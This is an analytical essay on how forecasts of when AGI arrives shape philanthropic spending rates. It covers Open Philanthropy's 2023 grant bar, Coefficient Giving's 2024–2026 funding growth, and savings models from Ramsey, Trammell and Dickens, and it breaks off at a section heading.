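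Karnofsky announced that the bar for grants would have to rise. Until the staff knew by how much, they would pause most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, which tries to do the most good with its money and time. They would still make some urgent grants that seemed very likely to clear the higher bar. Before FTX collapsed, Karnofsky had gradually been moving toward less caution in funding, partly because people associated with FTX seemed to be succeeding that way, according to *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*. Afterward, he thought the case for caution was quite strong.

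The pause ended around the turn of the year. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023), published on January 30, describes how the staff set a new bar. They first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. Each team leader ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. The rankings drew on rough estimates of impact and on grantmakers' intuitions. The staff sometimes split a grant into parts, because the first $1 million may help an organization much more than the next.

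With the complete list, they could see which grants any given budget would have funded. To choose the budget, they calculated how much yearly spending would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. The amount of that capital depended on how Open Philanthropy would divide its money among causes. Longtermist work had received about 30% of the money through 2022, and they assumed it would receive 30% to 50% in the future.

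Finally, they divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and considered the cost of stopping at each tier. They agreed, "with a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tiers 1 to 4. They would also fund some tier 5 grants, such as those that took little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant dollars from those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have passed. In a comment on the post, Haydn Belfield counted 142 longtermist grants in the period, worth about $235 million. On that count, between $94 million and $165 million would have passed.

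Karnofsky said this did not mean the other 45% were bad grants. He expected total longtermist giving to stay level or rise, because Open Philanthropy now had a larger pool of projects to choose from, including ones FTX would otherwise have funded.

### Why Karnofsky used a budget

He agreed that a value-based bar would be better in theory. But he had tried formal estimates and seen other people's, and none had produced recommendations he understood and trusted enough to follow over his informal judgment. He thought estimates good enough to affect decisions would take much more work, and he preferred that staff spend that time finding and evaluating grants.

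One reader asked whether the weakest grant Open Philanthropy would now make was two or three times as good as the weakest it would have made before. Open Philanthropy had no good answer, and said that a large part of why it had ranked longtermist grants was that they are hard to put numbers on. A ranking shows which grants to drop when money is short, but not how much good is lost by dropping them, or whether the same money would do more good in 2035. So the staff needed another way to set the budget.

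### The arithmetic of 20 and 50 years

In a footnote, Karnofsky gave the percentages behind the guideline. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a fund that spends about 8% of its starting capital each year lasts about 20 years, one that spends about 5.5% lasts about 50, and one that spends a bit under 5% never runs out. These figures come from the formula used in the earlier $1 billion example.

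The table extends his figures to shorter horizons and also shows how much of the starting capital would be unspent if AGI arrived after five or 15 years.

| Years the money lasts | Yearly spending, share of starting capital | Yearly spending from $1 billion | Unspent after 5 years | Unspent after 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 23% | $231M | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | $130M | 56% | 0% |
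| 20 | 8% | $80M | 83% | 35% |
| 50 | 5.5% | $55M | 97% | 90% |
| Forever | 5% | $50M | 100% | 100% |

Karnofsky wrote that the difference in yearly spending between a 20-year and a 50-year horizon was "not huge." Cutting the horizon from 50 years to 20 adds $25 million a year to the budget of a $1 billion fund, and cutting it from 20 to five adds another $151 million. A 50-year fund can pay for most of its grants out of investment returns, so it spends only slightly more than a fund that lasts forever, while a five-year fund has to pay mostly out of capital.

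A funder who can't decide whether AGI is 20 or 50 years away can therefore set this year's budget without settling the question. The forecast matters a great deal if the choice is between five years and 20, because those budgets differ almost threefold.

The choice between 20 and 50 years matters more the longer a funder sticks to it. After 15 years, the 20-year fund has about a third of its starting capital left, while the 50-year fund still has nine-tenths. Karnofsky expected to adjust the spending rate over time, which would limit the harm from choosing the wrong horizon.

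The assumed split between causes affected the yearly longtermist budget more than the choice between a 20-year and a 50-year horizon. Raising the longtermist share of the money from 30% to 50% increases that budget by two-thirds, while shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 increases it by a little under half.

Open Philanthropy planned to start by spending less than 8%. Karnofsky said that under the new policy, spending could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the capital in 20 years. This implies a starting rate of about 4%, below the assumed return, so the capital would have grown at first. If spending doubled over five years and then stayed level, the money would last until about 2047.

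### A guideline without an AGI date

The guideline did not mention when AGI might arrive, and Karnofsky did not explain in the post why he had chosen 20 and 50 years. Periods of that length starting in 2023 would end in 2043 and 2073. The median in Cotra's 2020 forecast, about 2050, falls between those dates, so the guideline was compatible with it. The range could also have come from the donors' wish to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes, which Cotra had said in 2021 was why the staff usually planned over several decades.

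By January 2023, the guideline already looked slow compared with Cotra's newer forecast. Her median for transformative AI had moved to about 2040, and her 2022 probabilities imply a slightly better than even chance that it arrives before 2043. Even under the 20-year plan, the last grants would still be going out that year.

Readers noticed the mismatch. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked in the comments whether shorter timelines called for plans to spend at least the AI money within five to ten years. Robi Rahman argued that setting up a slow, 50-year stream of funding for AI alignment research made no sense if AGI was coming in 20 years.

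Karnofsky replied in March that spending everything in less than 20 years would not obviously be right, even if his median timeline were well under that. Open Philanthropy might want extra money for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would be clearer what to do. He also saw even a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines as some reason to hold money back. These are good reasons to keep a reserve, but they don't show how large it should be. A funder could save a quarter of its money for the slower scenarios and still spend the rest within ten years.

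He also said that faster spending could be justified if the grants just below the bar were good enough, but that the staff had looked over the ranking and didn't think they were. The budget-based bar therefore still depended on a rough judgment of whether weaker grants were worth making. A shorter forecast alone would not have been enough to make Open Philanthropy spend faster, because the staff would also have had to believe that making the grants they were turning down was better than waiting.

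Timelines influenced what the donors expected to spend. In February 2023, Karnofsky wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* that he was very concerned transformative AI could arrive soon, possibly within the decade, though he put the chance at no more than 50%. In a comment on that post, Moskovitz wrote that the couple and their advisers were underfunding work on existential risks. His reasons were the loss of FTX's fund and his own shift toward shorter AI timelines over the previous five years or so. He added that they had not spent their full theoretical budget in 2022 anyway, and he expected funding to increase.

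In a review of its work in 2023, Open Philanthropy reported that its annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to more than $750 million. That figure covers every cause, including global health, and the two years began before the pause, so it doesn't measure how much of the increase came from shorter AI timelines.

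## Where timeline estimates enter grant decisions

Open Philanthropy's spending guideline did not include an AGI date, but forecasts affected its giving in other ways. A forecast can lead a funder to enter a field, change which arrival dates it prepares for, or spend faster. Some of these decisions need more precise forecasts than others. A funder can enter a field on a rough belief that AGI might arrive within a couple of decades, but its yearly budget may depend on whether AGI takes three years or 15.

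### The 2016 decision to prioritize AI

In 2016 Karnofsky announced that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives the forecast behind this decision, which was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would find a chance of at least 1%. He wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

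He gave little weight to surveys. In the one he found most useful, researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on his technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

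In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that a chance of transformative AI within 20 years is urgent for a philanthropist, because donors have often had to support a field for a very long time before it paid off. He had previously held back because he thought AI would change so much before it became transformative that early safety research would be useless. That was less likely if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had also come across research problems that seemed worth working on whatever the date.

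At first the forecast affected staff assignments more than spending. Few AI grants were ready to make, so Karnofsky assigned senior staff to look for more, even though their time was scarcer than money.

The decision did not depend much on the exact number. Karnofsky thought the stakes more than made up for there being only a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years, so a forecast of 30% would have led to the same choice. He worried more that his closest advisers and the effective altruism community were reinforcing his views. To check, the staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly skeptical declined to talk.

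### Choosing which dates to prepare for

Two funders with the same budget should make different grants if they expect AI at different times. Suppose a fellowship for students does 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives after 2032, but only 1 if it arrives sooner, when most of the fellows are still studying. A tool for monitoring today's AI agents does 6 units if AI arrives sooner and 3 if it arrives later. If *p* is the probability of the earlier arrival, the fellowship is the better grant as long as

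10 − 9*p* > 3 + 3*p*

which holds until *p* reaches about 58%. A funder whose estimate rises from 50% to 65% should switch to the monitoring tool, without spending a dollar more in total.

In practice a large funder can pay for both. Most of Coefficient Giving's AI teams each cover a subject, such as technical research or policy, and hedge across a range of arrival dates. The exception is a team that Claire Zabel launched in 2025 to work out what the organization should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, her staff find and carry out new projects that would be especially helpful in that case. In March 2026 she was still building the team and sorting through possible projects. The team is the clearest sign that timelines affect what Coefficient Giving funds, because it would have no purpose if transformative AI were certain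 to be decades away. The organization's published totals do not show how much money goes through the team.

Shorter timelines have also led the grantmakers to put more effort into starting new organizations, as Muehlhauser explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Many important tasks have no existing organization to fund. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives better information security for AI companies as one example, and attributes the gap mainly to a lack of promising applications. A drawback under short timelines is that a new organization has to find a founder and hire staff before it can do anything. Berger expected such organizations to need far more of his staff's time per dollar at first and to make up for it later, perhaps in 2027 and 2028. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders.

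Whether it makes sense to fund a new organization depends on how soon the funder expects AGI. If the organization takes a year to get going, a funder who expects AGI in five years can expect four years of work from it before then. A funder who expects AGI in 18 months can expect only six months of work, and might do better to expand an existing group.

### The scale-up of 2024 to 2026

The plainest statement that AI timelines changed the pace of giving comes from global health funding. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. They ranked their reasons in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The main reason was that they expected more money to be available later. AI progress was a "secondary factor", and the donors' wish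 to spend faster came third.

AI safety giving rose just as steeply. The table compares Coefficient Giving's commitments in three areas. The global health figures for 2024 and 2025 are yearly averages of a three-year, $300 million commitment described in Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
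| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100M | about $100M | $1B |

Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 probably includes AI work that Coefficient Giving leaves out of this category.

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. But a few very large grants can make up much of a month's total. The $160 million for Resolution, Irving's new research organization, is more than the $157 million that the technical safety team gave in 2025 through over 200 grants. Commitments can also be spent over several years. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, so some of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

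The staff made these grants faster partly by shortening investigations and dropping some steps, especially for grants clearly above their funding bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, they approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Of all the grants above $20 million they have made for catastrophic risks, more than half were made in 2026.

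### How much of the rise timelines explain

Coefficient Giving gave shorter timelines and a possible wave of new donors as its two reasons for hurrying. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, who wrote the September announcement, now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and daily personal use of the systems. But according to the announcement, "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". If so, shorter timelines affected when the organization made its grants more than which ones it chose.

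The other rows of the table cast doubt on how much timelines explain. Commitments to AI safety are rising about sixfold in two years, but biosecurity had already grown fivefold by September, and GiveWell's recommendations are getting about ten times as much. Most of the growth could therefore come from a cause all three areas share, such as more money. But shorter AI timelines were also one of the reasons for the July increase in global health funding, and they are a reason to hurry on biosecurity if advanced AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to design.

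Larger assets explain part of the increase. Good Ventures had roughly 50% more available in December 2025 than at the end of 2023. If it had given the same share of its wealth to AI safety, its giving would have grown from $168 million to about $250 million, but it actually gave $351 million in 2025. By July 2026, Coefficient Giving expected more future money from both Good Ventures and other donors.

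The AI progress that raises share prices also shortens timeline forecasts, so funders' wealth and their timelines are hard to separate. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have a lot of money invested in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a similar point about the expected new donors, whose ability to fund independent scrutiny of AI companies depends on what those companies are worth.

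Better research opportunities explain much of the growth in 2025. Technical safety giving rose from $46 million to $157 million, which accounts for about 60% of the increase in the table. Coefficient Giving attributed the rise partly to the gains in research productivity that Berger had predicted and to a detailed request for proposals. A funder with long timelines would also have had reason to expand then.

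More staff and simpler procedures made the growth possible, but AI timelines partly explain the hiring too. Coefficient Giving aimed to hire about 70 people in 2026 partly because it wanted to give more, and timelines were one reason it wanted to. Even then, a shortage of grantmakers remained the main limit on growth.

The order of events also suggests that short timelines alone were not enough to increase giving sharply. In March 2026 Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had, and that his leadership team was paying more attention to the possibility that they were right. Yet he warned in the same letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Six months later it was on course to nearly triple. In between, the staff sped up their procedures, and the organization came to expect much more money in the future. The head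 of AI grantmaking may also have shortened their timelines further during those months, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### What a timeline-driven funder would do differently

A funder that expects AGI soon would spend a larger share of its capital each year, even if it were no richer, and would keep spending through a market crash as long as its forecast didn't change. It would also pay extra for speed, give less to work that takes ten years to produce results, and save little for the 2040s. A funder that is only richer would give more to every cause and accept somewhat weaker grants, but it would spend about the same share of its capital each year and cut back if its investments fell.

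Coefficient Giving's behavior fits parts of both descriptions. It is expanding across all its causes, and in global health it will now pay about $100 for a year of healthy life, up from about $50, as a richer funder would. But according to Stanford PACS, Tuna has said that she and Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate", which means they are also giving away a growing share of what they have. Higher salaries for grantees, bigger computing budgets and 12-day approvals are ways to get work done faster.

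The plan to prepare organizations for future donors makes more sense under longer timelines, because it works only if those donors have time to give and the organizations have time to use the money. A funder confident that AI would arrive within a year would see little value in it, while one expecting AI in five years might value it highly. Coefficient Giving seems to be planning for a range of timelines that includes both. On this evidence, shorter timelines explain the hurry and Zabel's team better than they explain the sixfold increase. A long fall in AI share prices while forecasts stayed the same would be a better test, since a funder acting mainly on its timelines would have little reason to slow its spending.

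### Global health and animal welfare

Funders who don't work on AI may also have reason to consider AI timelines. When Coefficient Giving explained the July increase, it argued that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health giving. A donor with a fixed sum for global health should then spend it sooner, while the need is greatest.

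The same reasoning can change which programs look best. Suppose one program relieves pain and does 5 units of good this year but nothing afterward. Another raises a poor family's income and does 1 unit a year for 20 years. Without AGI, the second program does four times as much good. Now suppose that AGI would make everyone rich, so that the income program adds nothing once it arrives. If the chance of that is *h* each year, the income program's expected value is

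(1 − (1 − *h*)^20) ÷ *h*

At 5% a year this is about 13 units, still far better than pain relief. At 20% a year it is just under 5, and the two programs are about equal. The example undervalues lasting benefits, since AGI might leave many poor people poor for years. It also applies differently to saving lives, because a child who survives malaria this year could live in the richer world, so a good outcome from AGI makes saving that child more valuable.

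A donor who takes short timelines seriously might do more good by moving money to AI safety. This is hard to dispute if the donor is free to choose any cause and thinks AI safety can use the money well. But many donors have committed to particular causes, and a specialist in vaccines may be a poor judge of AI research.

Coefficient Giving has only begun to adapt its own global health work. In June 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for projects on health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is 1% to 3% of what it committed to GiveWell's recommendations for the year. The projects could include research on how global health funders should respond to AI, or help for poorer countries whose workers might lose their jobs to it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says the "vast majority" of its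 work on health, science and economic growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI. Mousa, the program officer who announced the call, wrote that global health philanthropy has historically assumed the future would be fairly continuous with the past.

Animal welfare funders make a similar assumption. Coefficient Giving estimates that reforms already won with its grantees' help will improve the lives of another 10 billion farm animals over the next ten years, if the reforms stay in place. If transformative AI arrives in year three, most of those benefits would come in a very different economy. AI might help produce cheap substitutes for meat, which would make the reforms less important, or it might make intensive farming cheaper and harder to displace. Greater wealth might not help the animals either, since people tend to eat more meat as they escape poverty. So the case for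 spending global health money before AGI makes everyone richer doesn't fully apply to animal welfare. Funders there have a different reason to hurry, which is to win legal protections before new farming methods become established.

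## Simple models of how fast to spend when the deadline is uncertain

Karnofsky's percentages assume that a funder has already decided how many years its money should last, but a funder preparing for AGI doesn't know that number. Economists have a standard method for choosing a spending rate over time, which they can adapt to an unknown deadline.

### Ramsey's savings problem

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. Savings earn a return, so people who consume less today can consume more later. A philanthropist faces the same choice between doing good with grants now and investing the money to do more good later.

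The philanthropic version needs a yearly investment return, *r*, and a curve that shows how much good a year's spending does. The curve flattens as spending rises, which is a reason to spread the money over many years. The model also needs a discount rate, *ρ* (rho), which lowers the value of later results. The best plan does the most total good after discounting.

Michael Dickens, a donor who writes about philanthropy, says in his 2020 essay *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* that Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value people's welfare less just because it comes later. A donor who agrees with Ramsey may still discount later grants, because a government could seize the fund, its trustees could drift from its aims, or a catastrophe could make money useless. Dickens estimated the first two risks together at about 0.5% a year for an institution. He was much less sure how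 giving opportunities would change. The annual discount rate could fall by ten percentage points if donors quickly learn what works, which would be a strong reason to wait, or rise by ten points if other donors fund the best projects first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that Ramsey treated the future size of the population as given. The philanthropic version of his model also treats the discount rate as given. This assumption fits AI safety poorly, because the rate includes the risk of extinction, which funders hope their grants will reduce.

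### The case for patient giving

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, used this framework to argue that most philanthropists give too soon. He first made the argument in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference", or how much less people care about their own welfare because it lies in the future. Suppose investments earn 7% a year and investors discount their future welfare by 2% a year. If they are content with that return, the cost of making somebody better off must be rising by only about 5% a year. A philanthropist who cares equally about welfare at any date can then do about 2% more good by investing at 7% and giving next year. Compounded over 50 years, this comes to about 2.7 times as much good.

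Land prices show how cheaply a patient buyer can acquire influence over the distant future. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell said that a 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys land and leases it out for the first century therefore pays, on net, only about 10% of the price to own it after that.

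The argument assumes that investors really are impatient. Trammell thought this assumption was the most likely to fail, since people may prefer money now because future payments are uncertain rather than because they are impatient. The argument also requires that the donor care as much about later people as about those alive today, that the fund survive with its aims intact, and that grants help people at about the time they are made. Research can be an exception, because its benefits may grow faster than an investment.

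Saving also makes sense only if the present isn't an unusually good time to give, and Trammell made an exception for AI. He agreed that anyone who expects transformative AI within about a decade has "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". That holds whether AI goes badly or so well that few problems are left to solve. With longer timelines, he thought it was unclear whether to spend or save. AI could strengthen the case for saving by raising investment returns or helping institutions stay faithful to their founders' aims.

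Trammell estimated in the interview that effective altruist donors were giving away about 5% of their assets a year, which he considered a little high. He thought there was about a one in three chance that he would change his mind within five years.

### AGI as a constant yearly risk

Suppose money becomes useless to the funder when AGI arrives, and the hazard rate, *h*, is the same every year. The discount rate is then *ρ* = *h* + *δ*, where *δ* covers all other reasons to discount, such as the risk that trustees drift from the funder's goals. The calculations below are illustrative and set *δ* to zero except where noted.

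With a constant hazard rate, the chance that AGI has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). It falls to one half at the median date, so

*h* = ln 2 ÷ median

A median of five years gives a rate of about 14% a year. (The chance of arrival within any one year is slightly lower, at 13%, because the risk applies continuously.)

Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a year's budget adds the same amount of good. A fund starts with capital *W* and spends a fixed share *s* of what it has each year. Its capital then changes at a rate of *r* − *s*, and so does its budget. After *t* years, the logarithm of the budget is ln *s* + ln *W* + (*r* − *s*)*t*. Multiplying each year's good by e^(−*ρt*) and adding up all the years gives

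(ln *s* + ln *W*) ÷ *ρ* + (*r* − *s*) ÷ *ρ*²

A higher *s* raises the first term, because the fund gives more now, and lowers the second, because it has less to give later. The total is greatest when 1 ÷ (*sρ*) equals 1 ÷ *ρ*², or *s* = *ρ*. The fund should therefore spend a share of its capital equal to *ρ*, the hazard rate plus any other discount rate.

With logarithmic returns to spending, the investment return doesn't affect how fast the fund should spend, because two effects cancel exactly. A higher investment return lets the fund buy more later, which is a reason to save, but it also makes later budgets larger, so each dollar in them does less good.

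The best spending rate is therefore about 14% a year for a five-year median, 7% for ten years and 2.3% for 30. Each percentage point of other discounts changes these rates by one percentage point. For a funder with a five-year median, a 0.5% risk of losing the fund hardly changes the rate, but learning at the top of Dickens's range would cut it from 14% to 4%.

A level budget that exhausts the money in exactly five years starts at 23%, well above 14%, because it saves nothing for a longer wait. With a constant hazard rate and a five-year median, AGI has a one in four chance of taking more than ten years and a one in eight chance of taking more than 15. Holding money back for those cases leaves about 71% of the starting capital unspent if the fund earns 7% and AGI arrives right at the median.

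Open Philanthropy's 2023 guideline implied a starting rate of about 4%. Under this rule, that would be right for a median about 17 years away, in 2040, the date Cotra had given the year before. The match is probably a coincidence, since Karnofsky explained the guideline without such a formula, but a 4% rate was consistent with Cotra's forecast under one simple set of assumptions.

Trammell pointed out that the relevant capital includes the present value of future income. Suppose a field holds $10 billion and can count on future gifts with a present value of another $10 billion. With a five-year median, it should spend $2.8 billion in the first year, which is 28% of the money it holds.

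### Why the shape of returns matters

Nobody has shown that returns to AI safety grants are logarithmic. A more general model uses a number *σ* (sigma) for how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the year's budget grows. When the budget doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if *σ* is 1, the logarithmic case. It loses about 38% if *σ* is 0.7, and about two-thirds if *σ* is 1.59. The best spending rate is

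[*ρ* − (1 − *σ*)*r*] ÷ *σ*

A *σ* of 0.7 means that the good done in a year is proportional to spending to the power 0.3, so ten times the budget does about twice as much good. GiveWell sometimes uses a *σ* of 1.59, according to a comment on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, though a figure for global health is weak evidence about AI safety. The table assumes a 7% investment return.

| Median wait for AGI | Flatter decline (*σ* = 0.7) | Logarithmic (*σ* = 1) | Steeper decline (*σ* = 1.59) |
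| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| 10 years | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 20 years | 2.0% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 30 years | 0.3% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

The columns agree at ten years because the hazard rate is then almost equal to the investment return. The return from waiting a year roughly offsets the risk that AGI arrives first, so the fund spends its returns and keeps its capital intact. It should spend faster than this if the median is shorter, and more slowly if it is longer. How much faster or slower depends on *σ*. The fund can put most of its spending into whichever years look best if extra dollars lose value slowly, but should keep its budget fairly even if they lose value quickly.

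In the extreme case, a second dollar does as much good as the first, so the fund has no reason to spread out its spending. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* points out that the fund does more good by waiting another year as long as the discount rate is below the investment return. If the hazard rate is above the return, the fund should spend everything at once. At a 7% return, shortening the median from 11 years to nine would move the fund from spending nothing to spending everything.

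The 0.3% in the table is fragile for the same reason. Adding a 1% yearly risk of losing the fund raises it to 1.7%, while lowering the investment return to 5% instead raises it to 1.2%. If the median is more than about 33 years away, the formula gives a negative rate, which in practice means the fund always does better by waiting. For a funder with a five-year median, the shape of returns matters much less, since all three curves give rates between 11% and 17%.

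A constant hazard rate is also unrealistic. It implies that a funder who expects AGI in five years will still think it is five years away after a decade has passed without it. Cotra's 2022 probabilities imply a rate that rises through the 2030s and then drops. If returns are logarithmic, a funder can allow for a changing rate simply by spending a fraction of the fund each year equal to one divided by the average wait for AGI in years. For example, a forecast might give even odds that AGI arrives in the next five years or in the 50 years after that, with every date within each period equally likely. Its median is five years, but the average wait is about 16, so the fund should start by spending 6% a year rather than the 14% implied by a constant hazard rate with the same median.

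### Dickens's two models

Money might still be useful after AGI. Dickens argued in 2020 that AGI should raise the discount rate only to the extent that it would make money worthless, either through extinction or by making everyone rich. If a funder's median forecast for AGI is ten years away and they think AGI has a 60% chance of making money worthless, the logarithmic rule gives a spending rate of about 4% a year instead of 7%.

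*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) models all AI safety donors as one funder that decides every ten years how much to spend on research. The model's inputs are the starting capital, the investment return, and a median and spread for both the date of AGI and the amount of research needed to make it safe. In the model, if the funder has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, people survive and the remaining money does good in proportion to its logarithm. If not, everyone dies and the money is worth nothing.

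If the median forecast for AGI is around 2050, the best policy in the model is to save everything at first, then spend about 3% a year once the median is within a few decades. If the median is 100 years away, the best policy is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even if the median is ten years away, the best rate is only 5% a year for the first decade, falling to 1% or 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

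These rates are low largely because the model gives value to money the funder has left. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent much faster. With short timelines and low investment returns, the funder sometimes spent all its remaining money at once, usually in or shortly before the decade when AGI was most likely. Dickens gave leftover money value because he worried that a model with only one use for money would make fast spending look right by assumption.

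William Kiely, a commenter, preferred the earlier version. He argued that leftover money matters far less than whether people survive AGI, and that a funder following the new model would accept a slightly higher risk of extinction in exchange for a larger fund. He suggested setting aside separate money for other causes. This is a strong objection for a funder whose main aim is to prevent extinction. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI and mainly wanted to test whether timelines affect spending at all. The model provides better evidence on that question than it does for the 5% figure.

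Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, took a simpler approach to decide how fast to empty his own donor-advised fund. He assumed that his money would stop mattering once AI transformed the world, which he called the singularity. If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects while later ones draw on better information. Since he doesn't know it, he divides the money among the possible dates. With even odds of five and ten years, he would spread half the fund evenly over five years and the other half over ten. That means giving 15% of the starting balance in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five, if the singularity hasn't happened by then.

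Dickens applied this to two probability distributions for the time until a singularity. Both had a median of seven years, but one gave more weight to very long waits. Under either one, he would give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. He advised recalculating before every donation, since each year without a singularity changes the forecast.

The recommended rate under Dickens's 2026 rule is four times the 5% a year in his earlier model, and the shorter median explains only part of the increase. Under the 2026 rule, a donor who knew the date was ten years away would give 10% a year, twice what the earlier model recommends for a ten-year median. The 2026 rule also recommends faster spending than the logarithmic rule, which gives about 10% a year for a constant hazard rate with a seven-year median. In the example with two dates and no investment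 returns, the logarithmic rule gives 13.3% in each of the first five years and 6.7% in each of the next five. Dickens's rule gives early dates more weight because it averages the yearly budgets for the two dates, while the logarithmic rule sets a budget for the average wait.

He left out investment returns, which one commenter thought was a serious gap. The commenter considered 50% to 100% a year a reasonable expectation because some hedge funds that bet on AI had done so well. Dickens assumed about 5% after inflation and replied that stocks with exceptional returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterward. How much this dispute matters depends on how quickly the returns to giving diminish. If they are logarithmic, a donor with a seven-year median timeline would give 10% a year at either investment return. If they diminish more slowly, with *σ* at 0.7, the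 donor would give about 12% a year at a 5% investment return, but at 50% would give nothing and keep investing.

None of these models limits how much research a funder can buy in a year or includes a warning that AGI is close. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a more detailed model that allows for diminishing returns to research and for such a warning.

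### Objections to patient giving

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard 2025) objects to investing for a century to help the poor. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people today and they invest it at 7%, in 100 years they will have $8.68 trillion, the same amount a foundation would have if it invested the money for them. The foundation's delay gains them nothing, and they would probably rather spend some of the money now. Trammell replied that a donor should do what is best for people and their descendants, which may mean being more patient than the recipients would choose to be.

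Bouchard's second argument is that saving a life may become much more expensive. If a charity can save a life for $5,500 today, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people. If poor countries become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million in 2126, and the $8.68 trillion that the donor would have by then would save only about 1.2 million. Waiting would save more lives if the cost stayed below about $4.8 million, so the result depends on a century of economic growth that nobody can forecast well. Trammell had argued in 2018 that costs can't rise this fast forever, since poor countries eventually finish catching up, but a donor could have to wait more than a century for that.

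Very long-lived funds may also be hard to protect. Bouchard expects governments to outlaw them if they become large, and points out that most Western democracies already forbid them. Trammell's own historical example is the waqf, an Islamic charitable trust. Over the centuries, waqfs came to own more than a tenth of some economies, including Egypt's, but most were eventually lost to expropriation or the First World War. Trammell wasn't sure whether their size had made them targets.

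These objections are weaker against an AI safety funder that saves for five or ten years. Poor people can invest a cash gift themselves, but they can't use it to buy AI safety research later. A five-year reserve is also unlikely to outlast the laws that protect it. Bouchard's complaint about invented numbers applies more directly, because a funder has to guess both *h* and *σ*. With long timelines, a small change in either can change the recommended rate several-fold.

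How fast a donor should spend also depends on what other donors do. Trammell noted that a small donor who saves an extra dollar may cause a large one to spend an extra dollar. According to Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, a small donor who is more patient than the large one often does best to invest everything until they are rich enough to influence the large donor's spending schedule. A donor who thinks the field as a whole is spending too slowly should instead give as much as possible now.

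Donors who want the field to save more may have different reasons. One may think AGI is decades away. Another may expect it soon but see few good grants today, expect better ones just before it arrives, or believe that money will still be useful afterward. A third may distrust the large funders and want to keep some money out of their control. If strong evidence appeared that AGI was three years away, the first donor should start spending quickly, but a donor who expects money to be useful after AGI might not need to change anything.

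## The most detailed model: Cook and Corlouer's optimal schedule

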